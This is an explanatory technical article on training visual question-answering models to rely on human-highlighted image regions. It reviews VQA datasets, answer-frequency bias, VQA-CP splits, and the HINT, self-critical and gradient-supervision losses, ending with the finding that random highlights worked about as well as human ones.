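# Training visual question-answering models to rely on human-highlighted evidence regions

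## What does it mean for a model to answer from the right part of the image?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. For example, a VQA model might receive a photograph and the question "What color is the banana?" It returns a short answer, which researchers compare with people's answers to the same question. The usual training data consist of images, questions and answers, and don't show which part of the image justifies the answer. To supply that information, researchers have collected highlights, which are human marks on the image regions needed to answer a question, or labels that stand in for those marks. The evidence region is the part of the image that a highlight marks as important.

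Suppose a model is shown a photograph of ripe bananas on a fruit stall and asked what color they are. "Yellow" is the right answer, but it does not show that the model used the part of the image containing the bananas. A model that ignored the image could also answer "yellow", and it would give the same answer if the bananas were green. Antol and colleagues, who introduced one of the most widely used VQA datasets in *VQA* (2015), gave this question as an example of one that a model can answer without looking at the image.

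Skewed answer frequencies make this strategy effective. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions in that dataset that begin "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that begin "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" is 87% accurate. Part of the skew arises because people wrote the questions while looking at the image, and hardly anyone asks about a clock tower unless they can see one.

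Training rewards a model for its average accuracy over such questions. In the "Do you see a" group, a model can get 87% right from the opening words alone, so using the image can add at most 13 percentage points, and those are harder to gain. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) point out in *Taking a HINT* that the words "color", "banana" and "yellow" are identical every time they occur, while bananas look different in every photograph. A model that Goyal and colleagues tested without the image reached 48.2% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge.

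Goyal and colleagues tried to repair the data by asking crowd workers to find, for each question, a second, similar image with a different answer. The enlarged dataset became VQA v2. The workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions. The language-only model dropped to 41.4% on the new test questions, or 43.0% after training on the new data, which is still high for a model that receives no image.

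A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used the right part of the image, and "answering from the right part" needs to be defined by what the model does when the image changes. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) uses four conditions, which can be applied to the fruit stall. The model should still answer "yellow" when it receives only the bananas. It should be unsure when it receives everything except the bananas. Its answer should not change when the rest of the stall changes. And a method that explains the model should give the bananas a high importance score, a number that measures how much a region matters. No single condition is enough, since a model that ignores the image satisfies the first and third and fails only the other two.

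### Images as boxes, answers as a list

Most experiments with highlights used two models that are small by current standards. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of them, UpDn ("bottom-up, top-down"). An object detector finds a set of boxes in the image and describes each box by a feature vector of 2,048 numbers. The model uses the question to compute an attention weight for every box, then takes the weighted average of the box vectors. It combines this average with the question to score each answer in a fixed list of candidates.

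The second model, LXMERT (Tan and Bansal, 2019), also starts from detected boxes, always 36 per image, and adds each box's position to its features. One transformer encoder (a network of stacked attention layers) processes the words, another processes the boxes, and a third then processes both together. Tan and Bansal pretrained LXMERT on 9.18 million image-sentence pairs, including questions from three VQA datasets. Ying and colleagues later tested it on only one of their three datasets, which consists of synthetic scenes, because the other two overlap with the pretraining data.

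In this set-up, each region is a box, and hiding a region means changing one vector in a list, which is much more convenient for experiments than editing pixels. However, a highlight cannot direct the model to an object for which the detector has produced no box. Current vision-language models (VLMs), which read images and text and generate text freely, mostly lack such lists of boxes and answers.

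### Three sources of highlights

The only one of the three main datasets with marks made by people is VQA-HAT (for "Human ATtention"). To build it, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, showed crowd workers a blurred image with a question and let them sharpen parts of it by rubbing with the mouse. They tried three versions of the task:

- The worker saw the question and the blurred image, sharpened regions, and typed an answer. Workers often stopped too soon: asked how many players are visible, a worker might uncover two, answer "2" and miss the third.
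- The worker also saw the correct answer, and had to sharpen as few regions as possible so that somebody else could answer.
- The worker saw the answer and the sharp original as well, and had to imagine what a person without the original would need.

A second group of people then answered the questions from the partly sharpened images. Their accuracy was 75.2% with images from the first version, 78.7% with the second and 71.2% with the third, compared with 80.0% with the original images. Das and colleagues judged the second version the best. The dataset contains maps from about 800 workers for 58,475 training questions and 1,374 validation questions.

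The test with the second group shows that the sharpened regions are nearly sufficient for a person, but not that they are necessary. Das and colleagues point out that if a map covering the cat is enough to answer "What animal is present in the picture?", so is any larger map that includes the cat, and they consider the notion of a strictly necessary map ill-posed in the space of pixels. Training a model to be unsure when the highlighted region is removed assumes that nothing outside the region reveals the answer, and nobody checked this when collecting VQA-HAT.

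Das and colleagues also compared the human maps with the attention maps of two VQA models of the time, the Stacked Attention Network and the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network. They reduced each map to a 14 by 14 grid, ranked the cells by importance, and computed the correlation between the human and model rankings. The models scored between 0.25 and 0.26, while the correlation between two people given the same question and image was 0.623. A saliency model that predicts where people look in an image, without receiving the question, scored 0.497, higher than either VQA model.

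Much of that last figure reflects a shared bias towards the centre of the picture. People tend to ask about things in the centre, and a synthetic map that favours the centre correlates with the human maps at 0.458. When Das and colleagues removed every human map that correlated positively with this central map, the saliency model's correlation fell to −0.063 and the VQA models' correlations fell to between 0.038 and 0.114. The VQA models' remaining agreement with people does seem to depend on the question. But it is hard to say how poor 0.114 is without a figure for agreement between people on the reduced set.

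GQA provides highlights without anyone having to mark them. Hudson and Manning, who describe the dataset in *GQA* (2019), started from photographs with scene graphs, which list the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them. They generated questions from these graphs, each with a functional program, the series of reasoning steps that leads to the answer. For "What color is the cup to the left of the laptop?", the steps would be to find the laptop, find the cup to its left, and read off the colour. Ying and colleagues use the boxes around the objects in the program as the highlight. This method scales very well. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) puts the full dataset at 22.7 million questions on 113,018 images, with 1,878 possible answers. The drawbacks are that the questions sound less natural and the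 highlight is only as accurate as the scene graph.

CLEVR-XAI avoids that second problem because its scenes are synthetic. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) built it in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* to test which explanation methods point to the right pixels, which required an exact mask of the relevant objects for every question. Simple questions concern one object and complex ones can concern several, according to *benchmarking neural network explanations*, a note from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD. Ying and colleagues use the masks as training highlights instead. They describe the dataset as controlled and low in noise but poor in visual variety and vocabulary. A gain on CLEVR-XAI is therefore good evidence that a loss can work, but weaker evidence that it will work on photographs.

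"Important" can thus mean what a person chose to uncover, what a question program refers to, or what is known to be relevant from how a scene was generated. These can differ. For example, a person asked about the cup may not sharpen the laptop, even though the program always includes it.

### From a highlight to a score for each box

UpDn and LXMERT work on boxes, so a highlight made of pixels has to become one number per box. Selvaraju and colleagues proposed the rule that Ying and colleagues also use for VQA-HAT and CLEVR-XAI:

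s = E_in / (E_in + E_out)

Here E_in is the average importance of the pixels inside the box and E_out the average importance of the pixels outside it. If E_in is 0.6 and E_out is 0.2, then s = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. A box that is exactly as important as its surroundings gets 0.5.

Several training objectives require each box to be labeled important or unimportant, so Ying and colleagues set a threshold for each dataset, 0.55 for VQA-HAT and 0.85 for CLEVR-XAI. The box with s = 0.75 is important under the first threshold and unimportant under the second. Since s depends only on the ratio of inside to outside, a box meets the 0.55 threshold if its pixels are on average about 1.2 times as important as those outside, and the 0.85 threshold if they are about 5.7 times as important. The strict threshold suits CLEVR-XAI because its pixels count as 1 inside the mask and 0 elsewhere, while VQA-HAT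 needs a looser one because people make its maps with a mouse and the maps are smeared.

The rule does not penalise oversized boxes. If a box contains the whole mask, E_out is zero and s is 1, however much irrelevant scenery the box also contains. GQA uses a different score because its highlights are already boxes. It divides the area shared by the detected box and the nearest relevant box by the total area the two cover. This gives oversized boxes a lower score, but a detected box twice the size of the object it contains still scores 0.5, which passes the GQA threshold of 0.3.

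| | VQA-HAT | GQA | CLEVR-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | photographs | photographs | synthetic scenes |
| Origin of the highlight | regions people sharpened | objects in the question program | exact object masks |
| Box score | importance inside against outside | overlap with a relevant box | importance inside against outside |
| Threshold for "important" | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| Training questions with no important box | 1% | 8% | 1% |
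| Training questions used by Ying and colleagues | 36,000 | 101,000 | 83,000 |

Ying and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at examples and limiting the number of questions with no important box. These questions still count towards the ordinary answer loss, but not towards the objectives that use highlights.

### Hiding a region, and scoring what the model relies on

A model built for a list of box vectors cannot easily take an empty slot, so hiding a box means overwriting its vector with filler values. The Replace function is the rule for doing this. Ying and colleagues tried several versions, which gave different results, and chose to fill every position with −1. If an image has 36 boxes and five are important, the "evidence only" input keeps those five vectors and fills the other 31, and the "no evidence" input does the reverse. Because detected boxes overlap, a banana whose own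 box is hidden can remain partly visible in the larger box around the stall.

Importance scores from people come from highlights. Those for a model come from an explanation method, and four kinds recur in this literature.

**Attention** uses the weights that UpDn already computes for each box as the explanation, so it requires no extra computation. But Selvaraju and colleagues object that the layers after the attention step can still ignore the visual content, so a model may attend to the bananas and still answer from the words of the question.

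**Gradient** methods measure how much an answer's score changes when the features of a box change slightly. They take the derivative of the score with respect to each number in the box vector and add up the results. The advantage over attention is that every layer between the box and the answer affects this value. However, it only describes small changes, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if the box were removed.

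**Leave-one-out** scores box j as the model's output on the full image minus its output after the Replace function overwrites box j. This method can underrate redundant evidence. If two boxes both show the bananas, removing either one may not change the output, leaving both with scores near zero.

**SHAP** handles combinations. It hides many random subsets of boxes, records the output each time, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which boxes were present:

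f(x_s) ≈ f(x_0) + e_1 s_1 + … + e_d s_d

In this formula, s_j is 1 if box j was visible and 0 if not, f(x_0) is the output with every box hidden, and the fitted coefficient e_j is the importance score of box j. The fit weights the subsets unequally, following a scheme from game theory. A full explanation requires at least as many runs of the model as there are boxes.

These methods can disagree about the same model and image, so two properties of an explanation need separate names. Plausibility is how closely the explanation resembles the human highlight. Ying and colleagues measure it by the rank correlation between the two sets of box scores, much as Das and colleagues did with pixels. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model relied on, and it does not depend on the human highlight.

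Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the model's input and measuring how its answer changes. Suppose a model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.90, and an explanation ranks a quarter of the boxes as most important. If the model still gives 0.85 when it receives only those boxes, but 0.30 when it receives only the others, the explanation correctly identifies what the answer depended on. Ying and colleagues call the first drop (0.05, where lower is better) Sufficiency and the second (0.60, where higher is better) Comprehensiveness, and average both over the top 10%, 25% and 50% of boxes. Their Sufficiency measures an explanation, whereas the sufficiency objective in later work on training is a loss that trains the model to answer correctly when only the human evidence region is visible.

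The saliency model in the study by Das and colleagues shows that a map can be plausible without explaining a model's answer. Its maps resembled the human ones more closely than the attention of any VQA model in the comparison did, but they had no connection with how any model arrived at an answer.

### Tests in which the old habits stop paying

A model that learned the answer frequencies in the training questions keeps its advantage if the test questions have the same frequencies. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, therefore rearranged the existing VQA data into new splits called VQA-CP ("changing priors"). They pooled the training and validation questions, grouped them by opening words and correct answer, and put each group entirely in either the new training set or the new test set. "What color is the …" questions with the answer "white" might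 go to training, and those with the answer "black" to the test. In the first version of the split, the most frequent answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test.

The procedure also keeps the test fair. In VQA-CP v2, the training questions contain 99% of the content words in the test questions, and the 1,000 most frequent training answers cover about 96% of the test answers. So the answer "black" does appear in training, but not after that question opening. The training and test images also come from the same source.

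| Model | Accuracy on VQA v2 | Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Question only, no image | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| Stacked Attention Network | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling (2016 challenge winner) | 59.7% | 36.3% |

The challenge winner lost 23 points and the model without an image lost 27. Much of what the winner had learned was evidently the same kind of thing that the model without an image had learned. VQA-CP is a narrow test, though, because it changes the distribution of answers but not the images. A model that recognises tennis from the colour of the court and ignores the racket relies on the wrong region, but VQA-CP would not necessarily lower its score.

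Ying and colleagues split each of their three datasets to test models on both in-distribution questions, drawn like the training questions, and out-of-distribution questions, drawn with a different mix. They grouped questions by their first few words and divided each group 80 to 20 between an in-distribution pool and an out-of-distribution test set. Some groups went mostly to the pool and others mostly to the test set. The training, development and in-distribution test questions all come from the in-distribution pool. As described, this rule mainly changes how common each type of question is, whereas VQA-CP changes which answers go with a type.

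Out-of-distribution accuracy depends heavily on how the data is divided. On CLEVR-XAI, UpDn trained on answers alone scored 71.4% in distribution and 36.8% out of distribution. When Ying and colleagues repeated the division at random three times, the in-distribution score stayed between 69% and 70%, but the out-of-distribution score was 50.4%, 57.7% and 58.8%. Training methods can therefore be compared on out-of-distribution accuracy only when they use the same split.

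## How can a loss make the model's attention or gradients match human highlights?

An alignment objective is a loss that makes a model's importance scores resemble human ones. A researcher has to choose how to compute the model's scores and how to measure their distance from the human highlights. Using attention as the scores takes the least computation.

### Copying human attention maps

VQA-HAT covers only about a tenth of the questions in the original VQA dataset. To get targets for many more questions, Qiao, Dong and Xu (2017), in *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering*, trained a separate network to predict the human attention map from an image and a question. The network produces three rough maps on a 14 by 14 grid, and a small recurrent layer merges them into one. Training minimises the squared difference between the merged map and the human one. Qiao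 and colleagues then ran the network on every question in VQA v2 and used the predicted maps as targets in place of human-drawn ones.

The predicted maps correlate with human maps at 0.668, higher than the 0.623 between two people's maps. The network can score higher without being better than people at finding the right regions, because it is trained on many people's maps and learns what they have in common. Such an average often agrees with one person's map better than a second person's map does. The shared bias towards the centre of the picture probably contributes too.

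The VQA model itself trains on a sum of two losses:

L = L_answer + λ L_attention

L_attention is the squared difference between the model's attention map and the predicted human map, and λ sets its weight. On the test-dev questions of VQA v2, accuracy rose from 61.84% to 61.99% for a model that computes two attention maps per image, and from 61.55% to 61.66% for a model that computes one. Qiao and colleagues conclude that human-like attention helps, but they give no error margins, and a difference of 0.15 points could easily come from the random seed. Answer frequencies are also similar in the training and test questions, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model stopped guessing from the question's wording.

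Applying the loss to a merged attention map may have weakened the supervision. An extra recurrent layer produces this map by merging the attention maps that the model uses to weight the image, but the layer plays no part in answering. It could learn to produce a human-like map even when the model's own attention is not human-like.

### From attention to gradients

Selvaraju and colleagues tried a more direct version on UpDn, penalising attention weights that ranked the boxes differently than people did. Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 was 39.37% with the penalty and 39.49% without it. This fits their objection that later layers can ignore attention.

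A model can attend to the right region even when its answer barely depends on that region. Suppose an image has one box, described by a single number p, and the score for "yellow" is o = a·b·p, where a is the attention weight and b is a weight in the final layer. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.01, the model attends to the box as a person would want, but raising p by 1 raises the score by only 0.009. An attention loss can change a but not b. The gradient of the score with respect to p is α = a·b, so a loss on α changes both weights.

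Selvaraju and colleagues call their method HINT, for Human Importance-aware Network Tuning. It gives box r the importance score

α_r = Σ_i ∂o_gt / ∂P_i^r

Here o_gt is the model's score for the correct answer, and P_i^r is the i-th of the 2,048 numbers that describe the box. HINT uses the correct answer even when the model scores another answer higher, because people marked evidence only for correct answers and because it is hard to say what good evidence for a wrong answer would be.

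Training with this loss requires a gradient of a gradient, because the loss depends on α, which is already a derivative of the score with respect to the input. Updating the weights requires the derivative of the loss with respect to them, so the software has to differentiate α again, this time with respect to the weights. In the toy model, ∂α/∂a = b and ∂α/∂b = a. In a real network, a library such as PyTorch records the first backward pass and then differentiates through it.

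Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether gradient scores or attention weights better reflect what the model uses. They hid boxes and measured how much the score of the predicted answer changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradient scores but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

Later evidence is less favourable to gradients. Ying and colleagues compared explanation methods on UpDn and found attention among the most faithful. On CLEVR-XAI, hiding the boxes with the most attention lowered the model's confidence by 20.5 points on average, while hiding those with the largest gradients for the correct answer lowered it by 16.0. They had trained their models on images with random boxes hidden, which may account for some of the difference. Later layers can ignore attention, but how much they do so seems to vary between models.

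The gradient score can also be near zero for a box that matters a great deal. It sums 2,048 derivatives, one for each number in the box vector, which gives the effect of raising every number by the same small amount. Large positive and negative derivatives can cancel in this sum.

### Three boxes, worked through

Human scores lie between 0 and 1, while gradients have no fixed scale, so HINT compares only the order of the boxes. It looks at every pair, finds those that the model ranks the opposite way from people, and adds up the gaps between the model's two scores:

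L_HINT = Σ |α_r' − α_r| + λ L_answer

The sum runs over the misranked pairs, and λ is 10 in the VQA experiments.

In the fruit stall example, one box surrounds the bananas, one the crate they lie in, and one the awning. Suppose the human scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the model's gradients for "yellow" are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. People rank the bananas above the crate but the model does not, which adds 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 to the ranking penalty. The model also ranks the bananas below the awning, which adds 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Both people and the model rank the crate above the awning, so that pair adds nothing. The total penalty is 0.5.

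Cosine similarity is another way to compare the two lists. It multiplies them item by item, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists as vectors:

cos = (0.9·0.2 + 0.5·0.6 + 0.2·0.3) / (√1.10 · √0.49) = 0.54 / 0.734 ≈ 0.74

A value of 1 means that the lists are proportional. The table shows how the two measures respond to other gradients.

| Gradients for bananas, crate, awning | Ranking penalty | Cosine with human scores |
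|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.15 (all halved) | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 0.31, 0.30, 0.29 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 | 0.99 |

In the third row, the ranking penalty is zero because the order is right, even though the model hardly distinguishes the bananas from the awning. The second row shows a more serious problem, which is that halving every gradient halves the penalty although the model relies on the same boxes in the same proportions. If a model ignores the image, its gradients are zero everywhere, so its ranking penalty is zero too. Only the answer loss counteracts this, and it does so weakly when the question alone predicts the answer.

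Selvaraju and colleagues trained UpDn normally, then fine-tuned it with the HINT loss. Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose from 39.49% to 46.73% with highlights for only 6% of the training data. Using highlights for 1.5% of the data raised it by about 5 points. On the ordinary VQA v2 validation questions, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.85% to 63.38%. The rank correlation between gradients and human scores rose from −0.09 to 0.18, which is still weak.

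### When a wrong answer depends on the right box

HINT's loss uses only the gradients of the correct answer's score. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, point out that a wrong answer's score can depend on the same box as the correct answer's. In one example, the question is "What is the man eating?" and the correct answer is "banana", but UpDn answers "hot dog", which is much more common in the training data. The score for "banana" correctly depends on the box containing the banana, but so does the score for "hot dog".

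The first of the two parts of Wu and Mooney's method is a looser ranking loss, which does not try to reproduce the exact human order because human maps often spill over onto neighbouring objects. They take the six boxes with the highest human scores as candidates. For each candidate, they add up the amounts by which the gradients of boxes outside this set exceed the candidate's. The loss is the smallest of these sums, so it is zero when at least one candidate has a gradient at least as large as that of every box outside the set.

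If the candidates at the fruit stall are the bananas and the crate, the looser loss is already zero because the crate's gradient of 0.6 exceeds the awning's 0.3. HINT's penalty for the same gradients was 0.5. The looser loss tolerates imprecise highlights, but it doesn't penalize a model for relying on the crate.

The second part penalises wrong answers. Wu and Mooney take the candidate box v* that gave the smallest sum, and up to five wrong answers that the model currently scores above the correct one. The penalty is

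L_crit = Σ_a w(a) · (S(a, v*) − S(a_gt, v*))

where S(a, v*) is the gradient score of box v* for answer a, and a_gt is the correct answer. The weight w(a) is small when the two answers have similar meanings, as "cow" and "cattle" do. Suppose the model prefers "brown" to "yellow", the crate has a score of 0.8 for "brown" and 0.6 for "yellow", and w is 0.5. The penalty is then 0.5 · (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.1. It disappears once no wrong answer outranks the correct one.

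Wu and Mooney report 49.17% accuracy on VQA-CP v2 with VQA-HAT highlights, averaged over three runs, compared with 39.7% for UpDn. Accuracy is 49.45% with candidates from VQA-X, a dataset of written explanations. In an ablation with VQA-X, most of the gain comes from the looser ranking, which reaches 47.8% without the penalty on wrong answers.

They also counted how often the model gives a wrong answer that is more sensitive to v* than the correct answer is. The rate fell from 35.5% of all test questions to 20.4%. Part of this drop reflects fewer wrong answers overall, but the rate among wrong answers also fell, from roughly 59% to 40%, so the penalty appears to work as Wu and Mooney intended.

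The human highlights contributed much less. Wu and Mooney also built candidate sets without them, by taking the nouns in the question and answer and finding detected objects with similar names. These sets contained only 54.3% of the objects in the VQA-HAT sets, yet accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 48.47%. On VQA v2, the method with VQA-HAT highlights was less accurate than UpDn (62.2% compared with 63.5%), although Wu and Mooney describe it as at least harmless when training and test data have the same distribution.

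### Taking the direction from a masked image

HINT and self-critical reasoning both reduce the gradient of a box to one number. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, supervise the whole gradient instead. They use counterfactual pairs, two inputs that differ as little as possible but have different correct answers. For VQA, they create the second input by masking the boxes that overlap with the human attention map, and they label every answer to it as wrong. Only about 7% of the training questions have a human map and therefore a counterfactual.

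The difference between the two inputs is a direction in the space of box features. Moving from the masked image to the original brings the evidence back, so the score of the correct answer should rise in that direction. The loss compares the model's gradient g with the target direction ĝ:

L_GS = 1 − (g · ĝ) / (‖g‖ ‖ĝ‖)

The loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the gradient and its target. With 36 boxes of 2,048 numbers each, both vectors have 73,728 entries, one for each number, so positive and negative derivatives within a box do not cancel as they do in HINT. The target is zero for every box that stays the same, so the loss also discourages gradients outside the highlight, which other methods penalise separately. Teney and colleagues estimate that the loss adds two backward passes per batch.

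Adding the loss to a strong baseline that already trained on the masked images raised accuracy on the VQA-CP test from 46.0% to 46.8%. On a second test, where the model receives only the regions that people looked at, accuracy rose from 44.2% to 46.2%. In-distribution accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.4%.

Teney and colleagues tested whether it matters which inputs are paired when training a model to recognise objects in photographs. Correct pairs raised average precision on edited images from 64.0% to 65.2%, while random pairs gave 63.9%. This suggests that the direction between two matched inputs carries information in that task, but it is not evidence about human highlights in VQA.

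### Which questions improved?

The gains on VQA-CP look different when the questions are separated by type.

| Training | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, as run by Selvaraju and colleagues | 39.49% | 45.21% | 11.96% | 42.98% |
| with attention ranking | 39.37% | 43.02% | 11.89% | 45.00% |
| with HINT | 46.73% | 67.27% | 10.61% | 45.88% |
| UpDn, as reported by Wu and Mooney | 39.7% | 42.7% | 11.9% | 46.1% |
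| with self-critical reasoning (VQA-HAT) | 49.17% | 71.55% | 10.72% | 47.49% |
| Strong baseline of Teney and colleagues, with masked images | 46.0% | 61.3% | 15.6% | 46.0% |
| with gradient supervision | 46.8% | 64.5% | 15.3% | 45.9% |

HINT adds 22 points on yes/no questions and 3 on "other" questions, which include those about colours and objects, but loses 1 on number questions. Self-critical reasoning shows the same pattern, and gradient supervision improves only the yes/no score. HINT beats attention ranking by 24 points on yes/no questions but by only 0.9 on "other" questions, which considerably weakens the case for supervising gradients rather than attention.

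Yes/no questions are a poor basis for such conclusions. Teney and colleagues warn that a model can score more than 62% on them in VQA-CP by answering at random or by always giving the same answer. The UpDn baselines score only 43% and 45%, presumably because they learned answer frequencies that no longer hold in the test set. Any training that weakens their reliance on those frequencies could add many points without directing the model to the right box. This fits a later finding, which Ying and colleagues recount, that the improvements persist with random highlights.

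Teney and colleagues wanted to compare their method with HINT but could not reproduce HINT's published results, even after long discussions with Selvaraju and colleagues. They report that the HINT paper contains errors and inconsistencies, that its results are extremely sensitive to one training setting, and that those results come from a single run. They also object that most work on VQA-CP selects models on the test questions, which defeats the purpose of an out-of-distribution test. They instead selected models on 8,000 held-out training questions.

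The large gains did not carry over when Ying and colleagues reran both ranking losses on UpDn, with new splits and a separate development set for choosing models. On CLEVR-XAI, out-of-distribution accuracy was 36.8% with the answer loss alone, 38.0% with HINT and 37.3% with Wu and Mooney's loss, each plus or minus about one point. On GQA, both methods were within 0.2 points of the baseline. On VQA-HAT, where the team counted only "other" questions, both scored slightly below it.

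### Matching proportions with a cosine

Ying and colleagues' alignment loss uses the cosine between the human and model scores, with one score per box as in HINT. Shrinking all the gradients does not reduce this loss, and the loss does not require a threshold for which boxes count as important.

Their paper prints the objective as the cosine similarity itself:

L_align = cos-sim(e, ẽ)

where e is the list of human scores and ẽ the list of model scores. Taken literally, this has the wrong sign. Training minimises a loss, and minimising the similarity would push the model away from the highlights. Elsewhere the paper describes the objective as penalising disagreement, and models trained with it came to agree more with the highlights. The intended loss must therefore be the negative of the cosine or, equivalently for training, one minus the cosine. In the fruit stall example, the second form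 gives a loss of 0.26 for the original gradients and 0.01 for those in the last row.

Ying and colleagues tried several explanation methods for computing the model's scores. Expected Gradients, which takes the gradient at random points between the real input and a blank one rather than only at the real input, worked best for this objective. Accuracy on in-distribution development questions was 71.8% with Expected Gradients, 71.1% with attention and 71.0% with the plain gradient, so supervising plain gradients worked no better than supervising attention in this comparison.

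| UpDn on CLEVR-XAI | Answer loss only | With alignment |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 71.37% | 72.04% |
| Out-of-distribution accuracy | 36.80% | 41.61% |
| Plausibility (rank correlation × 100) | 28.82 | 37.20 |
| Accuracy with only the evidence region visible | 48.82% | 61.19% |
| Average confidence with the evidence region hidden | 55.17% | 64.22% |

The 4.8-point gain out of distribution is much larger than the gains from the two ranking losses on the same data. It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the cosine, since the explanation method and loss weight also differ. The human highlights do seem to matter, because in a model trained with all of the paper's objectives, using random highlights in the alignment term alone lowered out-of-distribution accuracy from 43.78% to 39.58%.

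The rise in plausibility reflects more than the model learning to minimize the alignment loss. Ying and colleagues measured plausibility with a different explanation method from the one in the loss, scoring each box by hiding all the others. Accuracy with only the evidence region visible also rose by 12 points, although the loss never trains the model on such images.

These results come from synthetic scenes and from a split on which the baseline did unusually badly out of distribution, so the size of the gain may not be typical. The method may also suit UpDn better than transformers. Ying and colleagues tuned the weight of the alignment loss and settled on 1 for UpDn but one millionth for LXMERT. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, the term probably had very little influence on LXMERT.

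In the last row of the table, the aligned model was more confident in its answers than the baseline when the evidence was hidden, although a model should be unsure in that case. Alignment constrains how the score responds to small changes in a complete image, and this evidently did not train the model to handle images with the evidence removed entirely.

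## Why did random highlights work as well as human ones?

HINT and self-critical reasoning both raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by 7 to 10 points. Human highlights may have directed the models to the right image regions, or the extra loss may have improved training regardless of what was highlighted. A random-highlight control can separate these explanations by repeating the training with the same questions and loss, but with highlights that carry no information about where the evidence is. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) reports this control for both methods, and accuracy hardly changed.

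### Four kinds of highlights

Shrestha and colleagues trained UpDn on answers alone for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and then fine-tuned it with one of the two methods. For HINT they used the VQA-HAT maps, and for self-critical reasoning the explanations in VQA-X. They repeated the fine-tuning with four kinds of importance scores:

- human scores, as in the original methods
- irrelevant scores, equal to one minus the human score, so that a box people scored 0.9 gets 0.1
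- fixed random scores, drawn once for each box between 0 and 1
- variable random scores, drawn again in every epoch, so that no box stays important for long

The table gives average accuracy over five runs. Its last three rows come from a loss, explained below, that uses no highlights.

| Training | VQA-CP v2, training | VQA-CP v2, test | VQA v2, training | VQA v2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
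| UpDn, answers only | 84.0% | 40.1% | 83.4% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.7% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant | 71.2% | 48.0% | 73.5% | 60.3% |
| HINT, fixed random | 72.0% | 48.1% | 73.0% | 59.5% |
| HINT, variable random | 71.9% | 48.1% | 72.9% | 59.4% |
| Self-critical, human | 75.9% | 49.1% | 77.9% | 61.3% |
| Self-critical, irrelevant | 75.7% | 49.2% | 74.1% | 59.1% |
| Self-critical, fixed random | 70.0% | 49.1% | 78.0% | 61.4% |
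| Self-critical, variable random | 69.6% | 49.2% | 78.1% | 61.5% |
| Zero-target loss, fixed 1% of questions | 78.0% | 48.9% | 80.1% | 62.6% |
| Zero-target loss, changing 1% | 77.6% | 48.5% | 80.0% | 62.6% |
| Zero-target loss, all questions | 75.7% | 48.2% | 79.9% | 62.4% |

On the VQA-CP v2 test, the four versions of each method score within 0.2 points of each other. The irrelevant scores are the most telling, because they direct the model away from the evidence and should have hurt performance if the location of the highlight mattered. A weak copy of HINT can't explain the result, since this one scored higher than the published 46.7%.

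### Similar answers, slightly different boxes

Two models can have the same accuracy but answer different questions correctly, so Shrestha and colleagues compared the versions in more detail. They divided the test questions into 5,000 subsets, computed each version's accuracy on every subset, and used Welch's t-test to check whether the averages differed by more than chance would explain. The p-values were all 0.3 or higher between versions of the same method, and zero to the precision reported between any version and the original UpDn. Any real difference between versions of the same method is probably small because their averages are so close, although a high p-value does not prove that two models are equally accurate.

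Shrestha and colleagues also counted how often two models were both right or both wrong on the same question. HINT with human highlights agreed with the other HINT versions on 89.7% to 91.9% of questions, and with the original UpDn on 83.6%. They conclude that the versions do not work in fundamentally different ways. But the three HINT versions without human highlights agreed with one another more often, on 93.9% to 96.9% of questions. The human highlights apparently changed which questions the model got right without changing how many.

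Accuracy by question type gives a better idea of what changed.

| Training | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, answers only | 41.1% | 12.0% | 47.2% |
| HINT, human | 65.2% | 13.8% | 47.5% |
| HINT, fixed random | 66.9% | 13.8% | 46.9% |
| Self-critical, human | 70.3% | 11.5% | 48.0% |
| Self-critical, fixed random | 74.7% | 12.2% | 45.1% |
| Zero-target loss, fixed 1% | 69.8% | 11.3% | 47.8% |

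With self-critical reasoning, human and random highlights tied in overall accuracy, but human highlights were 2.9 points better on "other" questions, which are the hardest to guess, and 4.4 points worse on yes/no questions. Most of the 2.9-point advantage arose because random highlights lowered accuracy on "other" questions below that of UpDn. Human highlights improved on UpDn by only 0.8 points on these questions, and the training loss that uses no highlights improved on it by 0.6.

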